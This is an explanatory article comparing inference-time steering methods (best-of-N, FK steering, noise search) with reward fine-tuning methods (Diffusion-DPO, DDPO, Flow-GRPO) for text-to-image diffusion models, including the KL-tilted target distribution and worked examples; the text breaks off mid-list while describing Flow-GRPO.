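# Inference-time steering and reward fine-tuning of image generators compared

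## What are inference-time steering and reward fine-tuning?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images. It produces convincing pictures, but they often depart from the prompt by omitting an object, showing five apples instead of four, or putting gibberish on a sign. Two families of methods try to improve the results using a reward, a function that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score. Inference-time steering keeps the generator's weights fixed and changes how the software samples or selects images, which requires extra computation for every picture. Reward fine-tuning changes the weights in one round of training so that the model's ordinary samples score higher afterwards.

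The same reward can be used at inference time or for fine-tuning. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, built one scorer and used it both to select among finished images and to train a generator. Research on both approaches focuses on diffusion and flow models with downloadable weights, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a common test bed.

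### From noise to image

Generation starts from an array of random numbers, each drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Displayed as a picture, the array looks like television static. The network was trained on images with varying amounts of this noise mixed in, and learned to estimate the clean image. At each step of generation, the network estimates the clean image from the current array, and the sampler moves the array slightly towards that estimate. This repeats a few dozen times, with coarse structure emerging first and fine detail later.

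Diffusion models and flow models differ mainly in how their designers derive this procedure. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that the various formulations share one backbone, a velocity field that carries noise to data over time. In a flow model the network outputs the velocity directly. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) writes one denoising step as

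$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v_\theta(x_i;\, t_i, c)$$

where $x_i$ is the current noisy image, $c$ the encoded prompt, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $t$ a time that falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image).

Every evaluation of $v_\theta$ is a forward pass through a large network, and these passes account for most of the computation needed to generate an image. Researchers therefore measure computation by the number of function evaluations (NFE). Taking more, smaller steps raises the NFE, but Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that quality typically levels off after a few dozen steps. They propose using extra computation to search for better starting noise instead.

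That proposal makes sense because nothing in the formula above is random, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture. Users control the noise through a seed, a whole number from which the software generates it. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), which introduced a widely used deterministic sampler, compared images made from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps. Images made with 20 steps and with 1,000 steps shared most high-level features and differed in minor details.

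Some seeds are also better than others. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts for four objects of one type in front of a given background, using every combination of eight seeds, eight object types and eight backgrounds. Each seed tended to place objects in its own regions of the picture, and images from seed 50 generally matched the prompt more reliably than those from seed 23. Stochastic samplers, however, add a little fresh noise at each step, so the starting noise alone doesn't determine the image. Several methods in both families depend on this extra randomness.

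### Classifier-free guidance

Ordinary sampling from a base model nearly always includes one correction already. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without its conditioning input (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in a text-to-image model) by leaving that input out at random during training. According to Lai and colleagues, developers typically leave it out about 10% of the time. At each denoising step the sampler then runs the network twice and exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes:

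$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

With $\omega = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted output. Larger values push the image harder towards the prompt and usually make the samples more alike. (Ho and Salimans use $w = \omega - 1$ instead.) Studies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium commonly set $\omega$ to 4.5. Each step needs a second pass, so a 40-step image takes 80 function evaluations.

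The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes classifier-free guidance as a standard component of current diffusion and flow models. This guidance involves no reward, and comparisons of steering with fine-tuning normally treat it as part of the base model. Reward guidance also adds a correction to each sampling step, but the correction comes from a scorer.

Generating an image in dozens of steps is slow, so developers train a student network to reproduce in one to four steps what a slower teacher does in many. Both families have methods for these step-distilled models. *ReNO* (2024) optimises the starting noise of one-step models against a reward, and *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that take four steps.

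### What a reward measures

Many rewards come from human preferences. Annotators see two images for one prompt and choose the better one, and developers fit a network $r$ so that the difference between its scores predicts the choice. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ for prompt $c$ is $\sigma(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *ImageReward* (2023) uses 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. PickScore, the scorer released with *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), learned from the choices of users of an image-generation service and predicted such choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people. The newest model in the HPS (Human Preference Score) series, *HPSv3* (2025), uses 1.17 million comparisons.

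The annotators for HPSv3 weighed beauty, fidelity to the prompt and overall coherence in one choice, so a preference score combines all three, and an attractive picture of the wrong thing can score well. Su and colleagues tested how well the scorers capture an image's content by checking whether they rated a correct caption above an incorrect one for the same image. On WhatsUp, a set of questions about where objects are, ImageReward was right 52.0% of the time, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%, while guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 reached 85.9%, but the general vision-language model it was trained from scored 97.0%, so the preference training had made it worse at judging where objects are.

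Automatic checks don't depend on taste. The best known is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which tests six skills with 553 short prompts. An object detector finds and counts the objects in an image. To check positions, the program compares the centres of the detected boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check colours, it crops the image to each object, greys out the background, and has an image classifier choose among eleven basic colours. An image is correct only if it matches every element of the prompt, and the overall score is the average over the six skills. In a test on 1,200 images, the benchmark agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

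Some skills are much harder than others. The last column below gives the share of images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got right before any fine-tuning (Zhang and Liu, 2026, *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*).

| Skill | Example: "a photo of ..." | Prompts | Correct images, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a bench | 80 | 84% |
| Two objects | a carrot and a couch | 99 | 50% |
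| Counting | four benches | 80 | 55% |
| Colours | a purple bear | 94 | 71% |
| Position | a cup left of an umbrella | 100 | 16% |
| Attribute binding | a black kite and a green bear | 100 | 37% |

These figures follow a stricter rule than GenEval's official one, which allows extra objects in most skills. Zhang and Liu required exactly the requested number, as does the version of the check that developers use for training. Over all prompts, the same base-model images score 0.64 under the official rule and 0.51 under the strict one, so GenEval numbers from different papers are not always comparable. The training version also gives partial credit, such as 0.75 for an image with one cup and one umbrella in the wrong arrangement.

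Text recognition is another automatic check. A prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it, a recognition program reads the sign, and the reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text and $N_e$ the number of single-character edits that separate it from the text in the image. A sign that should read OPEN and reads OPFN scores 0.75. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) groups this check with GenEval under the name "verifiable rewards", as opposed to preference rewards.

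A detector can recognize only a fixed list of object classes, 80 in GenEval's case, but a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text and answers in words, has no such list. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) turned these models into scorers by asking them one yes-or-no question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes". The method requires no preference data and accepts any prompt, though the score's accuracy depends on how well the model perceives the image.

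### One prompt, two routes

Suppose a user wants "a photo of a cup left of an umbrella". The user can generate sixteen images from the base model, each with a different seed, and keep the best. This is best-of-N, the simplest form of steering, with N equal to 16. Either the user or a reward, such as the yes/no question, can be the picker that chooses among the images. A judge then decides whether the chosen image is correct. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses separate pickers and judges in its main comparisons, because a judge that shares the picker's blind spots will accept the picker's mistakes.

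The other route is to use a model that someone has already fine-tuned. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the GenEval check as the reward, on about 33,000 distinct prompts that did not include this one. The user generates a single image with the fine-tuned model.

Zhang and Liu tried the prompt on both models. The base model produced no correct image in its first 32 attempts and four in 128. The fine-tuned model was correct 32 times out of 32. To express what repeated attempts are worth, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples for a prompt is correct. From $n$ samples of which $m$ are correct, the standard estimate is

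$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four successes in 128, pass@16 is about 0.42, which is the chance that the user's sixteen images include a correct one. The picker would still have to spot it, so pass@k is an upper limit on any picker's success rate. This prompt is a hard case that tests the base model's weakest skill. When the prompt asks for a single bench, one image from the base model is usually correct.

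Other inference-time methods are more elaborate than best-of-N. Reward guidance adjusts each denoising step toward a higher score. Particle methods denoise several samples in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the others along the way. Noise search looks for a starting noise whose image scores well, either by trying many noises or following gradients.

Fine-tuning also takes several forms. Reinforcement learning scores images the model generates and makes high-scoring ones more likely, as in DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse images without a separate reward model; Diffusion-DPO is the standard example. Direct backpropagation computes how the reward would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to increase the reward.

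Many developers fine-tune a model by training only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on. The original weights $W$ stay fixed, and the add-on adds the product of two thin matrices to them, giving $W + \lambda BA$. Users can merge the add-on into the weights, so that generating an image takes exactly as much compute as before, or remove it to recover the base model. They can also set $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, as Zhang and Liu did with the Flow-GRPO add-on, to get a model partway between the base and fine-tuned models.

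Reward fine-tuning of image generators dates from 2023. ImageReward appeared that year together with ReFL, an early direct method, and DDPO and DPOK introduced reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO followed in May 2025 and prompted a surge of work. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers related to it since the middle of that year. Systematic search over starting noise began slightly later than reward fine-tuning, with ReNO in June 2024. In January 2025, Ma and colleagues proposed a general framework that treats the scorer and the search algorithm as separate choices. A tutorial on steering published that month, *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), already had a chapter on combining steering with fine-tuning.

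## What distribution are both kinds of method aiming for?

A reward on its own makes a poor target. Scorers learn from a limited set of images and are reliable only on similar ones, so the picture with the highest possible score may be one that nobody would want. Theoretical work on both families therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, the objective is

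$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

Here $p$ can be any distribution over images, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's distribution. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,(p(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x))$ over images drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as $p$ favours images that the base model rarely makes. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty and is unrelated to the strength of a LoRA.

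*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective for fine-tuning, and *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* gives the same one for steering. Some papers write $\alpha$ for $1/\lambda$, and others absorb $\lambda$ into the reward.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

To solve the problem, first write both terms as a single average:

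$$\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right] = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}[e^{\lambda r(x)}]$, gives the tilted distribution:

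$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

Now replace $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$ with $Z\,p^*(x)$. The objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

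Tilting multiplies each image's base probability by $e^{\lambda r(x)}$ and rescales. Two images with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and an image the base model can't produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so a value of $\lambda$ means little unless the reward's scale is known.

At $\lambda = 0$ the tilted distribution is the base model. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring image that the base model can produce. If several images tie for the top score, they share the probability in their original proportions.

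### A worked example

Suppose the base model is right 30% of the time on some prompt, and the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for an incorrect one. With $\lambda = 2$, each correct image gains a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The share of correct images becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7} \approx 0.76$$

and the divergence from the base model is

$$0.76\,\ln\frac{0.76}{0.30} + 0.24\,\ln\frac{0.24}{0.70} \approx 0.45 \text{ nats}$$

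Best-of-4 gives the same result. If the picker always recognises a correct image, the method fails only when all four are wrong, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$. Apart from rounding, the whole distribution is the same too, because neither method changes the mix among the correct images or among the incorrect ones. (With a graded reward the two distributions differ, and the divergence of best-of-N follows a formula of its own.)

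| $\lambda$ | Correct images | KL divergence (nats) | Closest best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | N = 1 (30%) |
| 1 | 54% | 0.12 | N = 2 (51%) |
| 2 | 76% | 0.45 | N = 4 (76%) |
| 4 | 96% | 1.00 | N = 9 (96%) |
| ∞ | 100% | 1.20 | no finite N |

$\lambda = 2$ and N = 4 match here because the base rate is 30%. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt, while the factor for best-of-N varies with the base rate. On a prompt where the base model is right 5% of the time, $\lambda = 2$ gives 28% and best-of-4 gives 19%. On a prompt where it is right 70% of the time, $\lambda = 2$ gives 95% and best-of-4 gives 99%.

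Hard prompts require a large departure from the base model. Zhang and Liu's prompt for a cup to the left of an umbrella produced 4 correct images out of 128 from the base model. At that rate, $\lambda = 2$ would raise the share of correct images only to 19%. A model that always gets this prompt right must have a KL divergence from the base model of at least $-\ln(4/128) \approx 3.5$ nats on that prompt, whatever method is used.

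### Fitting the target or sampling from it

Fine-tuning fits a new model, with distribution $p_\theta$, to the tilted distribution $p^*$. By the derivation above, the objective equals a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \| p^*)/\lambda$, so every improvement brings the model closer to $p^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) made this argument for language models and described the training as variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution by the nearest one that a trainable model can represent.

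The new model can then sample with the usual amount of compute. Its remaining error is in the weights, because the network can't represent $p^*$ or training stopped short of it, and running the same sampler for longer won't remove that error. Most methods train directly towards the final target. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead moves the velocity field there gradually, through a series of distributions with increasingly strong tilts.

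Steering draws samples from $p^*$ without building a model of it. The simplest way is importance sampling, which Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*. This method generates $k$ images from the base model and picks one at random, with each image's probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(x)}$.

In the worked example with $k = 4$, if only one of the four images is correct, it has a 71% chance of being selected. Averaged over all possible sets of four, the user gets a correct image 61% of the time, compared with 76% under $p^*$. This gap closes as $k$ grows. Best-of-4 reaches 76% with the same four images because it always selects a correct image if there is one. The error of a steering method thus depends on how much computation the user devotes to each image.

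No efficient method can sample exactly from every tilted distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, cite proofs that the task is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards.

### The soft value function

Importance sampling wastes most of its work on images that turn out badly. A better sampler would intervene during denoising, and for that it needs to know how promising an unfinished image is. Count the denoising steps down, so that $x_T$ is the starting noise and $x_0$ the finished image, and assume that the sampler adds fresh noise along the way. The soft value of a noisy image is

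$$V_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \,\middle|\, x_t\right]$$

The average is over all the finished images the base model could still make from $x_t$. For small $\lambda$ the soft value is close to their average reward, and for large $\lambda$ it approaches the highest reward among them. In the worked example, a noisy image with an even chance of ending up correct has a soft value of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.5 \times 7.39 + 0.5) \approx 0.72$, compared with an expected reward of 0.5.

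The ideal denoising step reweights the base model's step by the soft value of the place it leads to:

$$p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\;\frac{e^{\lambda V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})}}{e^{\lambda V_t(x_t)}}$$

This is a proper distribution because $e^{\lambda V_t(x_t)}$ is exactly the average of the numerator over the base model's possible next steps. Multiplying all the steps together makes the intermediate values cancel. At the end $V_0 = r$, so a whole path from $x_T$ to $x_0$ has its base probability multiplied by

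$$e^{\lambda r(x_0)\,-\,\lambda V_T(x_T)}$$

The first part is the desired tilt. The second depends on the starting noise and causes trouble for fine-tuning, as shown below.

For diffusion models the ideal step takes a simple form. Each step of the base sampler is a Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the step is small, $V_{t-1}$ is nearly a straight line around $\mu$, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line only shifts its mean. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, give the result:

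$$\mu \;\longrightarrow\; \mu + \lambda\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla V_{t-1}$$

The ideal correction is therefore the gradient of the soft value function, scaled by $\lambda\sigma_t^2$. Uehara and colleagues prove the continuous-time version. They also warn against using the gradient of the reward at the noisy image instead, because the two gradients coincide only at the very end of denoising.

With the exact soft value, we could sample from $p^*$ without selecting among candidates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that all paths would then carry equal weight, so a single run would be a valid sample. In practice nobody knows the soft value, so steering methods use substitutes.

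Jain and colleagues describe the usual approximations. Methods first replace the soft value with the plain average of the reward, then replace that average with the reward of the network's current estimate of the clean image. In a test on two-dimensional data, this estimate was accurate late in denoising but close to random at the highest noise levels. In image generation, the early, high-noise steps fix the coarse layout.

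Even an unbiased sample of the possible endings gives biased guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi exactly solved the case of a Gaussian base distribution and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a chosen point. When the tilt is strong enough that the true tilted distribution has a third of the base model's variance, guidance based on one sampled ending per step leaves only about 14% of that base variance, so the results cluster too tightly. Sampling $k$ endings helps little, because it shifts the outcome by at most the order of $\sqrt{\log k}$.

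Their second case resembles the worked example. Outcomes fall into two equally likely groups. The reward is constant within each group but lower in one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Guidance built from sampled reward gradients therefore leaves the split at 50:50 however many samples it uses, whereas best-of-n raises the better group's share to $1 - 2^{-n}$. The exact soft value still has a useful gradient, because the chance of landing in the better group changes smoothly with the noisy image.

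### Tilting the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise decides everything, so the target can be restated as a distribution over noise. Let $g(z)$ be the image that the generator makes from starting noise $z$, and $p_{\text{noise}}$ the usual Gaussian. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, define a tilted noise distribution, which with $\lambda$ written out is

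$$p_{\text{noise}}^*(z) \;\propto\; p_{\text{noise}}(z)\,e^{\lambda r(g(z))}$$

Passing noise from this tilted noise distribution through the unchanged generator yields images from $p^*$. This works because ordinary noise yields images from $p_{\text{base}}$, and the extra weight on $z$ depends only on the image that $z$ produces. In the worked example, starting noises that lead to a correct image have a probability of 30% under the ordinary distribution and 76% under the tilted one. Best-of-4 achieves the same thing by selecting among seeds.

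The penalty is easier to control when working with noise, because it measures divergence from a known Gaussian instead of from the base model's complicated distribution over images. The data processing inequality guarantees that the images can't diverge from the base model's by more than the noise diverges from the Gaussian. Eyring and colleagues used this to train a network that outputs improved noise.

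*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) also points to Langevin dynamics as a way to sample the tilted noise directly. This method repeatedly moves the noise along the gradient of $\log p_{\text{noise}}^*$ and adds a small random disturbance each time. In the long run, the positions it visits follow the tilted distribution. Without the disturbances, it converges to a local maximum of the density and stays there.

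### The starting-noise bias

A natural way to fine-tune a diffusion model on the common objective is to keep the starting noise Gaussian and penalise each denoising step for differing from the base model's. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adjoint Matching* that this does not reach the target distribution. The best model under such a penalty takes the ideal steps described above, but its images carry the leftover factor $e^{-\lambda V_T(x_T)}$. The factor remains because training improves what each starting noise leads to but can't make the good starting noises more frequent.

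The bias depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the image. Suppose the 30% in the worked example is an average over two equally common kinds of noise, one that leads to a correct image 50% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, training raises these rates to 88% and 45%, for an average of 67% instead of 76%. If every noise had the same 30% chance of leading to a correct image, training would raise the rate to 76% and there would be no bias.

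At the other extreme, a deterministic sampler maps each initial noise to one image, so there is nothing to reweight. The share stays at 30%, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that naive fine-tuning then has no effect. Flow models usually sample this way, which is why *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) names flow matching as the case with the largest bias.

Uehara and colleagues had already proposed fixing this by learning the starting distribution as well. The ideal starting distribution is the Gaussian multiplied by $e^{\lambda V_T(x_T)}$, which cancels the leftover factor. In the example, it would draw 72% of the noises from the better half and restore the average to 76%. This requires training a second process to generate the starting noise.

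*Adjoint Matching* avoids the second process by changing the sampler during training. It adds so much fresh noise early on that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. All starting noises then have the same soft value, and the leftover factor becomes a constant that drops out. For the common flow models that mix image and noise linearly, with $t$ falling from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), this "memoryless" schedule sets the strength of the fresh noise to

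$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}$$

which is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. After training, users can return to the ordinary deterministic sampler and still draw from the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that no other training schedule allows a free choice of sampler afterwards.

The infinite noise at the start makes the schedule numerically unstable, and Dandapanthula and Boffi report that practitioners use milder schedules. In their Gaussian case, any milder schedule moves the average too little towards the reward and leaves too much variance. Guidance based on one sampled ending errs in the opposite direction, so the errors partly cancel when a method makes both.

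### Methods with a different target

Several well-known fine-tuning methods maximise expected reward with no KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues list the training methods of ImageReward and DDPO among them. Dropping the penalty differs from letting $\lambda$ go to infinity, because even in that limit the tilted distribution stays within the images that the base model can produce, whereas unpenalised maximisation can reach any images the network can be trained to produce. According to *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026), the distribution that results from unpenalised maximisation either diverges or collapses onto a maximum of the reward. Developers may stop training long before that point, but then the length of the training run determines the outcome.

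Uehara and colleagues measured the difference on short DNA sequences, where laboratory data supply the true reward. Fine-tuning without the penalty produced the same sequence every time and scored 1.0 on the learned reward and 0.76 on the true one. Their penalised method scored 0.99 and 0.88.

Greedy search also has a different target. In SVDD (soft value-based decoding in diffusion models), as Singhal and colleagues describe it, the sampler draws several candidates at each denoising step and continues from copies of the one with the highest estimated value. This corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$ and reduces variety. Optimising the noise for a single image likewise targets the single best noise, usually with a penalty that keeps it plausible under the Gaussian.

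A user who wants one good picture may prefer a search for the highest reward to a faithful sample. Jain and colleagues offer a version of their tree method for each. The sampling version chooses branches at random in proportion to $e^{\lambda V}$ and converges to the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows, while the other version searches for the highest reward.

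## How does each method work, and what access to the reward does it need?

The methods available to a developer depend largely on what information the reward provides. A record of past votes provides only pairs of images with a winner and a loser. An object detector or a paid rating service returns a score for any image. A neural scorer such as PickScore also provides a gradient, which measures how the score would change with each pixel. The methods below are ordered by how much information they need from the reward, starting with those that need only ranked pairs.

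### Ranked pairs: Diffusion-DPO

Training a generator against a reward model has several drawbacks, which Lai and colleagues list. Every update needs fresh samples from the current model, the developer has to host several large networks, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) manages without one by reading the tilted distribution backwards. Solving its formula for the reward gives

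$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z$$

The probability that people prefer $x_w$ to $x_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. Developers can therefore put the model they are training in place of $p^*$ and fit its weights directly to the votes.

Diffusion models add a difficulty, because nobody can cheaply compute the probability of a finished image. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO gets around it. Jensen's inequality bounds the loss over a whole denoising path by an average over single steps, and ordinary denoising errors approximate the probability of each step. One update then works as follows, according to *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025):

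1. Take a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt, and pick a random noise level.
2. Add noise to both images.
3. Denoise both with the model in training and with a frozen copy of the base model, and measure the four errors $e$.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss $-\log \sigma(-\kappa\Delta)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and

$$\Delta = \left(e_\theta^{w} - e_{\text{base}}^{w}\right) - \left(e_\theta^{l} - e_{\text{base}}^{l}\right)$$

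The loss falls when the model improves on the base model more at denoising the preferred image than the rejected one. It also falls when the model gets worse at denoising both, as long as it worsens more on the rejected image.

This procedure doesn't generate images or call a scorer. Two variants use different data. D3PO takes its noisy images from the model's own denoising runs instead of adding noise to finished pictures, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. Diffusion-KTO learns from individually rated images, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data without pairs.

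### Scores during sampling: best-of-N and FK steering

Best-of-N needs only finished images and a score for each, so it works even with a generator available only through a website. Like importance sampling, it generates every candidate in full, even those that go wrong early.

Feynman-Kac (FK) steering, the particle method of Singhal and colleagues, tries to move that computation to better candidates:

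1. Start $k$ samples, called particles, from different noises.
2. Denoise them with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.
3. At a few chosen steps, score the network's current estimate of each clean image.
4. Convert the scores into weights, using a function called a potential.
5. Draw $k$ particles with replacement in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.
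6. Continue to the end and return the image with the highest score.

The fresh noise is necessary because copies of a particle would otherwise develop into identical images.

Writing $r_t$ for the score at the current check and $r_{\text{prev}}$ for the score at the check before, the two main potentials are

$$G_t^{\text{diff}} = e^{\lambda (r_t - r_{\text{prev}})} \qquad\qquad G_t^{\text{max}} = e^{\lambda \max_{s \ge t} r_s}$$

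The difference potential favours particles whose scores are rising, and the max potential favours those that have scored highest at any point so far. The potentials along a path must multiply to $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$ for the result to approach the tilted distribution as $k$ grows. The difference potential meets this condition because the intermediate scores cancel. The max potential needs a correction at the last step that divides out the earlier factors.

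Singhal and colleagues used four particles, 100 denoising steps and $\lambda = 10$, with checks at 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 steps from the end. At that $\lambda$, a reward 0.2 points higher multiplies a particle's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Their reward, ImageReward, stays between −2 and 2, so a particle that reaches 2 early can't rise any further, and the difference potential gives it a low weight from then on. The max potential gave higher GenEval scores on every model they tried, but its particles were less varied.

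### Why early scores are unreliable

FK steering depends on the scores of unfinished images. The reward model scores the network's estimate of the clean image, which is an average over all the images that the noisy image could still become. Early in denoising, these possible images differ widely, so their average is blurry, and reward models may score it unreliably because they were trained on sharp images.

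In *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well early rankings match the final one, using 100 prompts from DrawBench, a varied set of test prompts. For each prompt, they started 16 samples from different noises, scored the clean estimates at intermediate steps, and compared each ranking with the final one. Early rankings correlated only weakly with the final ranking. This problem is specific to rewards of this type. Early scores are much more dependable in tasks such as filling in a missing part of a photo, where the score is a distance to known pixels.

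In a second experiment, they resampled only once and varied when they did it. Resampling midway helped most. Early resampling made no difference or did harm, and late resampling did little because the layout was already settled. A particle method therefore has a fairly short window in which scores are informative and the image can still change.

Another comparison used equal computation for each method, equivalent to eight full samples of 30 steps each, with ImageReward as the reward. The figures are GenEval scores in per cent.

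| Base model | Best-of-8 | FK steering, max potential | FK steering, difference potential | Difference potential with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 62.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| SDXL | 64.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.6 |

Ordinary FK steering had no consistent advantage over best-of-8 here. Singhal and colleagues found that it beat best-of-4 on all four of their models, but by only 0.3 to 2.2 points. The two changes in the last column address the weak early scores. One starts with 12 particles and reduces them to four, and the other raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero so that early scores have little influence. The rising $\lambda$ seems to matter more. On its own, it improved results with the difference potential on all four models, whereas the shrinking population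 on its own, tested with the max potential, lowered GenEval on two of the four.

Singhal and colleagues describe two ways to get better intermediate scores. One is to finish several images from each particle and average their exponentiated rewards, which multiplies the computation. The other is to train a new scorer on noisy images, so off-the-shelf rewards are no longer enough.

### Scores during training: DDPO and Flow-GRPO

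Policy-gradient training doesn't have to score unfinished images, because it waits for the final score and then adjusts all the steps that led to it. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO on this principle. They treat denoising as a series of decisions, in which each decision is the choice of the next noisy image and only the last one earns a reward. The probability of a whole image is out of reach, but each stochastic step is a Gaussian around a mean $\mu_\theta$ that the network computes, so its log-probability is exact:

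$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training multiplies the gradient of this expression by the final reward. If an image scores well, the update moves the network's mean towards the random steps the sampler took, which makes similar steps more likely.

Since the method uses only the reward's numerical value, any program that scores images can be the reward. Black and colleagues trained generators to make images that compress to small or large JPEG files. To reward fidelity to the prompt, they had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each image and measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

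Flow-GRPO adapts this to flow models and replaces the raw reward with a comparison inside a group. One round goes like this:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt with a stochastic sampler. The released models used groups of 24.
2. Score the finished images and compute each image's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, within its group.
3. Make the denoising steps behind above-average images more likely and the others less likely. Clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities limits the size of each change.
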